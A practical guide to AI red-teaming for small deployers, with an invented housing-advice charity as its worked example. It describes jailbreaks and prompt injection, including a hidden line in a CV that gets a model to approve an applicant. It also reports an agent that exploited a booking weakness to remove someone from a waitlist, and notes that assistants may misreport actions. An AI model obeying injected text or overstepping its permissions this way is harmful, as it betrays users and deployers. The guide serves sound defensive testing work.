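# Red-Teaming Services for Small Organisations: Realistic Testing Standards and Provider Accountability

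## What is being tested, and what providers sell

Red teaming an AI system means probing it as an adversary or a careless user would, to find its failures before they do harm. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Small organisations, such as charities and car dealers, rarely train their own language models. They rent one and build a chatbot, a document assistant or an agent (a program that takes actions as well as writing text) on top of it.

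The LLM application is the resulting product, including its instructions, data, filters and tools. The base model is the large language model it is built on. The deployer is the organisation that runs the application and answers to its users. The provider is whoever tests the application and reports the results, whether a consulting firm, a volunteer group or the vendor of a testing tool.

### The parts of an LLM application

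A hypothetical housing-advice charity has 12 staff and an AI assistant on its website. The assistant uses a hosted base model, retrieves information from 300 help pages, reads documents that clients upload and can book appointments.

Suppose a client of this invented charity uploads an eviction notice and asks how long she has to reply. The application first searches the 300 pages for relevant passages, a step known as retrieval. It then builds one long text from the charity's standing instructions, the passages, the notice, the conversation so far and the new question. It sends that text to the base model, which runs on another company's servers and returns a reply. A filter may check the text going into the model, the reply coming out, or both. If the reply contains a request to book a slot, ordinary program code passes the request to the calendar, which is one of the application's tools.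 The model produces only text, and what that text can do depends on the code around the model.

| Part | In the invented charity's assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A rented model, reached over the internet | The model's developer; the charity can pick another model and adjust a few settings |
| Instructions | Discuss housing only; send legal disputes to an adviser | The charity, or the agency that built the assistant |
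| Retrieval | 300 help pages | The charity, which can correct or remove a page |
| Filters | Checks for abusive or private content | Partly the company that hosts the model, partly the charity |
| Tools | Appointment booking | The charity, which decides what the tool may do and whether a person confirms it |
| Surrounding software | Website, upload form, calendar, access keys | The charity or its web supplier |

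A small deployer therefore controls a good deal, but not how the model was trained. If a test exposes a fault in the base model, the charity cannot retrain the model, but it can switch to another or restrict what the application does with the output.

### How these applications fail

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. As a harmless example, a model forbidden to insult people might refuse a direct request for insults but write them when a user asks for a scene from a play with a foul-tempered landlord.

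Prompt injection is text that overrides the application's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. For example, a visitor to the invented charity's site writes a message that purports to replace the housing-only rule, and receives a limerick about cats. The limerick breaks the charity's rule but none of the model developer's, which is roughly the difference between an injection and a jailbreak, although one message can be both and many people use the words loosely. German buyers will also meet the term "evasion attacks", which the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses for malicious inputs that get past a model's safeguards (Paganini, *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, 2025).

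In indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content that the application reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system adds a hidden line telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. The invented charity is open to the same attack wherever a client can upload a file.

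In a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database engine can treat commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so instructions and data differ only in how the model interprets them. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

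The remaining option is to limit the damage. David C advises owners of applications that can call tools to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An attacker could do little harm through an assistant that only quotes public help pages. Once the invented charity connects the calendar, a stranger's PDF could in the worst case fill every appointment for a month.

Data leakage is the disclosure of information that the user has no right to see. It can happen without an attack, as when a client asks the invented charity's assistant to confirm her appointment and the reply includes the name of the person booked after her. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model will output any private information in its input. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a contest with seven challenges in deliberately extracting data from simulated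 applications, and IMDA (2026) observed that simple prompting could be enough. It also found that applications might behave inconsistently across languages. Because the applications were simulated, the contest provides evidence about the skill an attacker needs but little about how often real products leak.

Many failures involve no adversary. The Microsoft team plays hostile users and ordinary ones, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when somebody has worked to extract it.

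### Two failures from 2023

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had an accidental failure of this kind in May 2023, when it was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot, Tessa, as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tested it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, then asked for more detail. Its replies included advice that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She sent NEDA the screenshots, and the charity took Tessa offline less than a day later, on 30 May.

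University researchers had built and studied Tessa as a rule-based program that could give only prewritten answers. Cass, the company that operated it for NEDA free of charge, later added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have agreed. The researchers' tests therefore did not cover the generative version that the public was using by 2023.

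Thompson also told reporters that "bad actors" had tricked the chatbot, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* (2023). That explanation is hard to reconcile with Maxwell's account, in which she asked what any visitor might ask. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity had already reported that Tessa was steering her towards "healthy" snacks, and the wording was quickly removed. Rauws recalled that Cass also dealt at once with a complaint about the generative feature in early 2023, though Thompson did not know which complaint he meant. By this account, Cass twice corrected an answer but the feature that could produce more such answers stayed on.

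The second case began in December 2023, when Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, and noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for computer code and got some. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), his screenshots spread and drew other people to the chatbot. One of them got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar, though Business Insider judged that the agreement was not legally binding. Fullpath, the supplier, switched the chatbot off at that dealership. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred other dealers were using the product.

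Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, reported 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and said that 99% of them failed, along with every attempt at actual hacking. These are the supplier's own counts, although Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. If the counts are right, about 30 attempts still succeeded. The dealership lost its chatbot despite the 99% refusal rate, because one success is enough to produce a screenshot.

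Both deployers had their chatbot from a supplier, and in both cases outsiders did the testing, in public, with no special equipment.

### Why exposure has grown

The people who teased the Chevrolet chatbot typed for hours, but attackers in 2026 can automate that work. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try them out. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that this software was originally meant for red teaming. Attackers now combine it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency found that it works faster than human attackers, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from failed attempts and costs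 little to run at scale.

That last property matters most to a small organisation. Many have relied, knowingly or not, on being too minor to attack, and that protection weakens as attacks take less effort. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said at the start of the month that attackers can now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations have long tolerated, as Martin reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Officials said then that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later the agency was describing incidents across several sectors. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which extends the warning to all organisations.

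None of this measures attacks on chatbots. The NCSC describes old weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two programs, and says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. For the invented charity, the rise is a reason to check the website and its keys first (the bottom row of the table above). The reasons to test the model's behaviour come more from incidents like Tessa, and from David C's worry that developers are building generative AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection, much as an earlier generation did with databases.

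### Red teaming and its neighbours

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American military planners adopted the colours during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer systems in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues think a red team should question a plan from the start, including whether the problem needs AI at all, and they regret that most AI red teaming instead looks for flaws in a finished model.

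Others complain that the term "red-teaming" is too loosely defined. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) call it a "big-tent idea" that may be valuable, but say that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". It therefore helps to compare red-teaming with three other activities that providers may offer a small deployer instead.

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model and compares the scores. It is easy to repeat, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a useful complement to their own work, but it can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. No public benchmark covers what the invented charity's pages say about eviction deadlines. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) likewise says that a bank chatbot's score can mislead unless the probes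 concern banking.

In practice, red teaming and benchmarking overlap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teamers traditionally wanted to know which weaknesses a system had and which attacks worked, but increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's stated goal. A tool that sends a fixed library of attacks and reports the percentage that succeeded is close to a benchmark, even if the provider sells it as red teaming.

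Conventional penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into ordinary software, and AI products need it as much as any others. In one video-processing application, the Microsoft team found an outdated component that let an attacker use a doctored video file to reach internal systems without manipulating a model. Such faults are usually reproducible and have a clear severity. A model, however, may give a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next, so testers have to repeat their tests. They also have to debate what counts as harm. The skills differ too. David C has noticed that many security professionals with web experience misunderstand prompt injection. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, lists conventional testing, checks that the model performs as specified, and AI security testing as separate strategies.

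The tests that the base model's developer has already run are useful, but they do not suffice for a deployer. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, argues in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* that an application differs from its model in context and complexity. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk, and each added data source or process is another place where something can break. In one Microsoft operation, testers injected text to learn the names of an application's internal functions, used a second injection to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the base model alone would have missed this attack because the functions were part of the application.

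### The market

Free open-source tools are the cheapest way to start testing. Microsoft's PyRIT is a programming framework that generates attack prompts, sends them and scores the replies. The AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot, which can run the tests in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. The foundation's guide, *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, lists the four risks the kit covers: made-up answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Free tools still have running costs. Someone must connect them to the application, and Moonshot's data-disclosure test relies on a commercial model as its LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

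Subscription platforms sell automated testing as a service. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow, costly and hard to repeat often, which helps explain the platforms' appeal. Consulting firms sell manual testing, in which specialists study one application and devise attacks for it. The German testing firm usd, in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), maintains that automated tools do valuable groundwork but cannot yet match experienced people at creative attacks that fit the context. The firm has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the work of such people. But Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built the automated tool PyRIT and depend on it, also insist on keeping humans in the work.

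Public schemes are the rarest kind. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. It accepted only applications that were live or about to go live, and required an outside party to test the application as well as its underlying model. Contests such as IMDA's, or the large one at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, train testers and produce general lessons, but a deployer cannot expect them to test its own product.

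All of these are called AI red teaming. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* aims to reduce this confusion. According to usd, buyers in German-speaking markets would commonly call the services in OWASP's guide pentests. So a quotation for a "pentest" may not include prompt injection, and one for "AI red teaming" may not include the upload form.

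The label matters less than the tools the testers use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. The testers need lockpicks to test the doors, but lockpicks would look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. A bank that equips its testers for the wrong job may wrongly conclude that it is safe. The invented charity would make the same mistake if it bought a library of jailbreak prompts when its main risk came from the documents that clients upload.

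## Deciding what to test and how deeply

A scope records which failures the testers will look for, which parts of the application they will attack, how many attempts they will make and what result counts as a pass. Two or three people who know the application can write one in an afternoon. Singapore's IMDA published a free method in its January 2026 Starter Kit, drawing on tests by more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Singapore has also proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that builds partly on the kit. Buyers outside Singapore may therefore see the kit's terms in providers' proposals.

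IMDA divides the work into identifying risks, testing for them and assessing the results. A small organisation gains most from the first step, because each risk it can sensibly set aside leaves more time for the other risks.

### Choosing the risks

Moonshot tests for four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. The kit adds a fifth, bias in decision making, which means recommendations or decisions that systematically treat some groups unfairly.

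IMDA suggests listing the application's common uses, asking which of the five risks could arise in each, and then judging whether the harm would be material. A risk is material if a bad output could damage the organisation's reputation, cause it legal trouble, or affect someone's safety or life opportunities. IMDA's worked example is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice. A summary might omit a condition or invent one, and the advice might be wrong or might recommend less care for certain groups. Inaccuracy and bias therefore matter most. IMDA treats data leakage and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns because only staff use the chatbot.

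Its reason for this is weak. The recruiter with the doctored CV was also using an internal tool, and a medical chatbot that summarises letters from outside the hospital has the same vulnerability. A scope should therefore list everyone who types into the application or supplies text that it reads.

IMDA offers a set of factors for rating risks more finely than "material" or "not material". Severity rises when the subject is high-stakes, when the people affected are vulnerable, when the public can reach the application, and when it connects to other systems. Likelihood rises when outputs take effect without human review, or when there are too many outputs for anyone to review properly. It also rises with open-ended input, complex tasks and a fine-tuned base model, meaning one that somebody has trained further on their own data. Several of these factors are design choices, so a deployer can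 lower some risks before paying for testing, for example by having a member of staff confirm each action.

The alternative is to start from a published risk framework and rate every entry. IMDA finds that this gives more reassurance when the stakes are high, while starting from what matters to the deployer is often faster but may need some justification afterwards. Few organisations with a dozen staff will want to rate every entry.

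*Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Goh, Khoo and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, recommends keeping the list of risks short by separating two risks only if that would lead to different remedies. It also recommends fitting the list to the product. A maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful content but a great deal about invented specifications, whereas in a companion chatbot, occasional inventions are tolerable but hateful content is not.

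The startup CREX runs a platform that estimates hotels' carbon emissions from their invoices, purchase records and electricity bills. It had no systematic way of identifying risks until it joined an incubator programme run by Meta, where IMDA and the consulting firm Deloitte advised it. It settled on three risks: invented emission figures, users who push the system towards a "zero-emission" report, and one customer seeing another's data. It ranked invented figures first because emission figures are its product.

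CREX then tied the model's answers to a verified database of emission factors and had people check the outputs. IMDA's *Team CREX* reports better control of made-up figures and much faster debugging, but says CREX had not yet set up formal tracking of hallucinations. The company had therefore identified and acted on its main risk but had no failure rate to show an auditor. A scope can prevent this by setting a test and a threshold for each risk as soon as it is identified.

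### Breadth, depth and a short budget

Breadth is the range of topics, kinds of input and user intentions that a test covers. Depth is how thoroughly testers examine each one, by repeating prompts, varying the wording, trying unusual cases and looking at the worst run as well as the average. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but acknowledges that no single number suits every test.

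When money is short, IMDA advises running a suitable subset of tests and paying for more only if the results are poor. A deployer can also run every prompt once and repeat only those that produced borderline replies. Risks that are not material should still get a small test as a basic precaution. For most small organisations, this means testing two or three material risks in depth and the rest lightly.

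Ready-made sets of questions cover only some of the risks a deployer needs to test. IMDA lists public benchmarks for undesirable content and common injection techniques, but none for data leakage or bias, because these risks depend on what data the application can reach and what decisions it influences. A deployer has to write these tests itself or pay someone to write them. IMDA accepts red teaming as a substitute where an organisation cannot afford to build a benchmark.

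OWASP recommends that testers skip any attack whose success the deployer could accept, but keep a record of it in case circumstances change. It also recommends agreeing on minimum coverage in advance and reporting every untested area as a finding. If nobody tested the upload form, for example, the report should list that gap alongside the faults, because readers will otherwise assume the form passed.

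### Setting thresholds before the test

A threshold is the pass mark for a risk. IMDA wants deployers to set it before testing, which forces them to decide what they can accept and keeps them from adjusting it to suit the results. They may revise it afterwards if they record the evidence. An unexpectedly harmful failure is a reason to tighten the threshold, while a new downstream safeguard may justify loosening it.

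Some failures call for a hard gate, a threshold of zero known failures. IMDA reserves hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or dangerous replies about self-harm, and for regulatory limits. Passing a hard gate shows that the application handled every known case in the test, but the failure could still occur because the same model may answer differently another time.

For everything else, IMDA recommends comparing the application with something familiar, such as the person who did the job before, a similar product, an earlier version of the application or the bare base model. Human performance is often the easiest comparison for a small organisation, since it needs only a colleague willing to answer the same questions. Comparing the software with a person also discourages the deployer from demanding perfection or excusing errors that the deployer would not accept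 from a volunteer.

### What a 95% threshold tolerates

GovTech's testing service, Litmus, sends 1,600 prompts to a government chatbot, covering security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses. IMDA explains this threshold by saying that most users are benign, that a chatbot should resist casual attempts to derail it, and that no application will withstand every highly creative attack.

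A chatbot tested on 1,600 prompts can give 80 unsafe responses (5%) and still pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on which prompts it fails. If 40 of the prompts concerned self-harm and the chatbot answered all 40 dangerously but made no other mistake, it would score 97.5%. For high-stakes cases, such as harmful specialised advice, GovTech says that a single failure requires investigation and mitigation whatever the overall score. IMDA similarly warns that even with a 99% pass rate, the remaining 1% may be the dangerous part.

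The score also depends on how hard the prompts are. In the pilot that led to Litmus, Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to produce 21 versions of each basic prompt. A chatbot that scored 99% on the basic prompts and 90% on the harder ones would pass a 95% threshold on the basic set but fail it on the harder set, and also on the two combined, where it would average 90.4%. On GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, which compares models on local prompts about hate, self-harm and similar subjects, the top third of models starts at 88% refusals, so some of the better models would miss a 95% threshold.

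A high score can also reflect an unhelpful product. Goh and colleagues often count a refusal as safe, and they warn that the score does not measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every question would score 100%. They add that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a product with a poor score may still be suitable for release if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely.

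The 95% default is reasonable for nuisances, provided that the deployer takes grave failures out of the average and puts them behind hard gates. Other organisations can copy this structure, though they cannot use the service itself. GovTech built it for the public sector, and the *Litmus* product page still labelled it a proof of concept in May 2025. Other organisations have less reason to copy the 95% figure, because GovTech chose it for government chatbots and Goh and colleagues doubt that anyone can give general guidance on what is "safe enough".

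### What the base model's tests already cover

A deployer can save hours by leaving the broadest misuse tests to the base model's developer, but how much it can leave depends on the model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a comparison by Scale AI, which red-teams models for their developers. In September 2026, Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and used 20 tactics to get the model to cooperate. An LLM judge marked a violation when a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

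The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two models stayed under 1%, or at most 18 violations. An organisation that switches to a cheap open model may therefore lose protection it didn't know it had, and should do more of its own testing. An organisation that rents a model with results similar to the best two can reasonably test for general misuse with only a small sample of prompts.

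The comparison is a limited guide to buying. Each prompt was a single message, so the test could not show whether a model would comply with requests it should refuse over a longer conversation. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents, since that is how attackers use them. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are defenders. A low violation rate does not show how often a model refuses their requests.

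Cyber misuse is also a minor concern for most small deployers. If somebody gets a housing charity's chatbot to write attack code, the charity will be embarrassed, but the attacker could have got the code from an open model. Comparisons of base models don't cover the charity's own pages, client files or uploads.

A base model that behaves well may behave worse once an application is built around it. Goh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data, adding retrieval or slightly changing the instructions made models less safe. A deployer can check for this cheaply by sending the same small set of harmful requests to the bare model and to the finished application. If the application does worse, the cause is probably something the deployer added and can change.

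### Three levels of depth

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends classifying AI systems by their autonomy, the sensitivity of their data and their potential impact. The three levels below build on that idea, but no standard prescribes them. The hours are planning estimates, which a deployer should compare with the hours recorded in real tests. Each level includes the work of those above it in the table, and an application belongs to the most demanding level whose description it fits.

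| Level | When it applies | Rough total hours | Who tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public answers | The application answers from public information only | 12–16 | Staff who know the subject | Skilled attackers; long conversations; flaws in ordinary software |
| Private data | It can read private data, or its users are vulnerable | 30–50 | Staff, plus an outside specialist for a day or two | Newly invented attacks; the hosting company's systems |
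| Power to act | It can book, send, pay, change or delete through tools | 60–100 | Staff, an AI specialist and a tester of ordinary software | The base model's training; suppliers' internal systems; attacks lasting months |

At the public-answers level, the main danger is that somebody believes a wrong answer. Staff are the best testers because they can recognise wrong answers. Checking the replies to a hundred questions, each asked twice, takes just under seven hours at two minutes per reply. Writing the scope and the questions takes most of the remaining time. The questions should include some that the application ought to decline, because it may invent an answer when its sources contain none.

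To check whether one user can reach another's private data, the tester creates two dummy users and tries to obtain one's information while logged in as the other. OWASP advises also testing retrieval separately from the model, by querying the search index with each user's credentials. If the index returns a passage the user has no right to see, the application fails the test even if the model does not repeat it. To test for indirect injection, the tester puts a harmless instruction in a document and submits it by the route a real user would take. Pasting the text into the chat window would bypass the software that opens and reads the file, and the fault may be in that software.

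An application with vulnerable users belongs at this level even if it holds no private data. Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, did not need access to anyone's records to give dangerous advice. The extra hours here should go to people who understand the users, because they may be more useful than another security specialist.

Once an application can act, testers also have to examine what it did, because a correct result is not enough if the application got it by a route it should not have taken. IMDA's January kit left such agents for later work, and on 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a second kit for them. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* says the kit has a four-step approach. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that it helps testers check which tools an agent used, what information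 it reached, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

Chee describes an AI agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test made up only of hostile prompts might have missed this problem, because the request was an ordinary one.

The weakness in that case was in the booking system, which is why it makes sense to include someone who tests ordinary software. OWASP recommends sending improper requests directly to the code that controls a tool, bypassing the model. A successful injection can override a rule that exists only in the application's instructions, but ordinary code that rejects a forbidden action will keep rejecting it whatever the model writes.

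A deployer that cannot afford testing at the power-to-act level can remove the assistant's ability to act without approval. An assistant that drafts a booking request for staff to approve is less convenient than one that makes the booking itself, but it needs much less testing.

### A one-page scope for the invented charity

Suppose the director of the invented housing-advice charity, one of its advisers and its web supplier meet for four hours. In the first hour, they list what clients use the assistant for and who supplies the text it reads. Staff write the 300 help pages, but uploads can come from anyone. In the second hour, they rate the risks. The adviser points out that a client who misses a deadline can lose her home, which settles the rating in the first row of the table. They set thresholds in the third hour and agree on testing hours and exclusions in the fourth.

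Because the assistant can book appointments, it belongs to the power-to-act level. It has only one tool, so the group plans for 60 hours, the bottom of the range. The invented scope follows.

| Risk | Failure the charity fears | Rating | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice | High | 40 questions on notices and deadlines, 20 on other pages, 10 that no page answers | Hard gate on deadlines; otherwise at least as good as a trained volunteer |
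| Data leakage | One client sees another's name, notice or appointment | High | 30 attempts using two dummy clients | Hard gate |
| Injection through uploads | Hidden text changes the advice or makes a booking | High | 30 harmless test documents sent through the real form | Hard gate |
| Undesirable content | A dangerous reply to a client in distress, or a needless refusal | High | 30 messages, some mentioning suicide or violence at home | Hard gate on dangerous replies; the adviser reviews each refusal |
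| Injection by visitors | The assistant writes limericks | Low | 20 attempts | 18 of 20 resisted |
| Bias | Different advice on the same facts when only the client's name changes | Low | 10 pairs of questions | The adviser reviews each difference |
| Misuse of the booking tool | Somebody books in another client's name or fills the calendar | High | 20 requests sent straight to the calendar code | Hard gate |

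The first six rows contain 200 test inputs. The group decides to run them all once and repeat the 160 in the high-rated rows twice more, which produces 520 replies. Reading them takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. The calendar requests need only one run because ordinary code normally handles the same request the same way each time. The afternoon itself took three people a combined 12 hours. The group also sets aside 15 hours for writing the questions and documents, 10 for outside specialists to attack the upload form and the calendar, and 6 for writing up the results.

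Twenty questions is a small number for all the topics the charity's pages cover besides eviction, and well below what IMDA suggests for a wide topic. The group accepts this because an adviser can usually correct a poor answer, such as one about a broken boiler, before it does lasting harm. The scope records the area as thinly tested.

The page lists languages other than English, photographs of documents, conversations of more than ten messages, and the website's general security apart from its access keys and upload form as "not tested". The adviser objects to excluding other languages, because many clients speak little English and IMDA's contest had shown that applications may behave inconsistently across languages. The budget does not cover a second set of questions, so the group keeps the exclusion and asks the web supplier to have the assistant offer those clients a telephone call with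 an adviser until somebody has tested other languages.

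## Running a low-cost test, step by step

A team without security staff can do most of this testing itself. It needs one person who can change the application's settings, usually the web supplier, and one or two people who know the users. They prepare a safe place to test, run a scanner, write prompts, hold a manual session, attack the uploads and tools, and read the results. At every step they should check that their tests reach the application, because a test that doesn't reach it produces no failures and looks like a pass.

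### Permission, a copy and a log

An LLM application usually runs on several companies' computers. Before testing, the deployer should get written permission from the web host, the base model's supplier and the supplier of each connected tool, since attacking a system without its owner's consent is a crime in many countries. The request should give the test dates, the accounts the testers will use, the parts they will attack and a contact phone number.

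In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer a useful model for the rules of a test. They used a live university network, listed the parts that testers could attack, and put everything else off limits, including outside vendors and cloud providers. They also banned anything that might lock accounts, interrupt a service or permanently damage data. While the AI agents ran, one person watched them and could stop them at any moment. A small team can do the same with a one-page list and a named person who can stop the test.

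If the team skips this step, the model's supplier may mistake the test for abuse and suspend the account. The application then returns error messages, which contain nothing harmful, so a scanner may count them as passes. A sudden run of short, identical replies is the usual sign of a suspension.

The team should attack a staging copy, a duplicate of the application that the public cannot reach. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) let language models attack a test network of five Windows machines. They advise rebuilding the network after each run because the attacks are destructive. A chatbot test does less damage, but it can still fill a calendar or send emails to real people.

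Apart from its fake clients, the copy should match the live application. OWASP specifies the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and configuration, and advises sending attacks through the application's own interface so that the test includes its filters. To check the match, the team can put ten ordinary questions to both versions. The wording will vary, but if one version answers a question that the other declines, their settings probably differ. The team should also check that the copy isn't connected to live systems, for example by booking an appointment for a fake client and seeing whether it appears in the real calendar.

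Each fake client should have an unusual name and reference number, so a text search can find a leak. If the supplier cannot make a copy of the application, the team can test the live one at a quiet hour with fake clients, leave out the attacks on its tools, and record that it left them out.

The next step is to turn on logging, because a chat transcript does not reliably show what the assistant did. The assistant can claim to have made a booking when it has not, or make one without mentioning it. For each reply, the log should contain the retrieved passages, the full text sent to the model, any filter's decision, and any tool request with its result. IMDA notes that an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, and only a record of the retrieved passages exposes that fault. To test the log, one person asks a question, uploads a file and makes a booking, and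 a colleague tries to work out what happened from the log alone.

### Choosing a scanner

A scanner sends many attacks to an application and grades the replies. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes the usual arrangement, in which one language model writes the attacks and another judges whether each one worked.

Four free scanners are realistic choices for a small organisation: promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and the AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) complain in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the first three require operators to write code or configuration and interpret the output themselves. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which offers a rival product, but their description of the skills needed is specific enough to be useful.

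| Tool | What it tests | Skill needed | Licence and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| promptfoo | A whole application or a bare model, with attacks written to suit the application | Editing a configuration file; using a command line | Open source; free up to 10,000 requests a month, more by quotation |
| garak | Usually a model, with dozens of types of probe for injection, bias, invented answers and other faults | Using a command line | Open source; free |
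| PyRIT | Models and applications, including long conversations, images, audio and files | Writing Python; choosing and combining attacks | Open source; free |
| Moonshot | The Starter Kit's risks and several public benchmarks | Clicking through web pages, once somebody has connected the application | Open source; free |

With all four, the deployer still pays for the replies of its own application and usually for those of the judging model.

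For most small deployers, promptfoo is the best starting point because it can test permissions and tools as well as the model's responses. Promptfoo counts each request to the target as one "probe", and the monthly allowance easily covers a test of a few hundred prompts. Attacks that the tool keeps rewriting until they succeed can use up the allowance faster. NVISO cites research in which one such method needed an average of 16.2 tries to break GPT-4o. At that rate, 160 prompts would use about 2,600 probes.

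OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, the company behind the tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work. A charity that rents an OpenAI model would then be testing it with a tool owned by the model's supplier, which is one reason to save the raw replies as well as the scores.

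Moonshot suits a team with nobody comfortable using a command line. The user selects the application, enters access keys for it and for the judging model, picks a risk and chooses how many prompts to send. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the report gives a grade from A to E, and a separate file contains every prompt and reply. The team should open that file even after an A, since an overall grade can hide a single dangerous answer.

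Garak is best used to check a new base model before switching to it. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents the tool as a way to run a first scan on hardware the reader already owns. PyRIT is the most flexible of the four tools, but it makes sense only if a volunteer or supplier can program.

### Running the scanner and paying for it

The team should begin with about 20 prompts and read every reply. This catches most faults in the set-up, such as an expired access key or a scanner that sends prompts straight to the model and bypasses the filters. The team can also use this first batch to estimate the cost of the full run. If 20 prompts cost 40 cents, 520 will cost about $10. Before the full run, the team should set a spending limit with the model's supplier.

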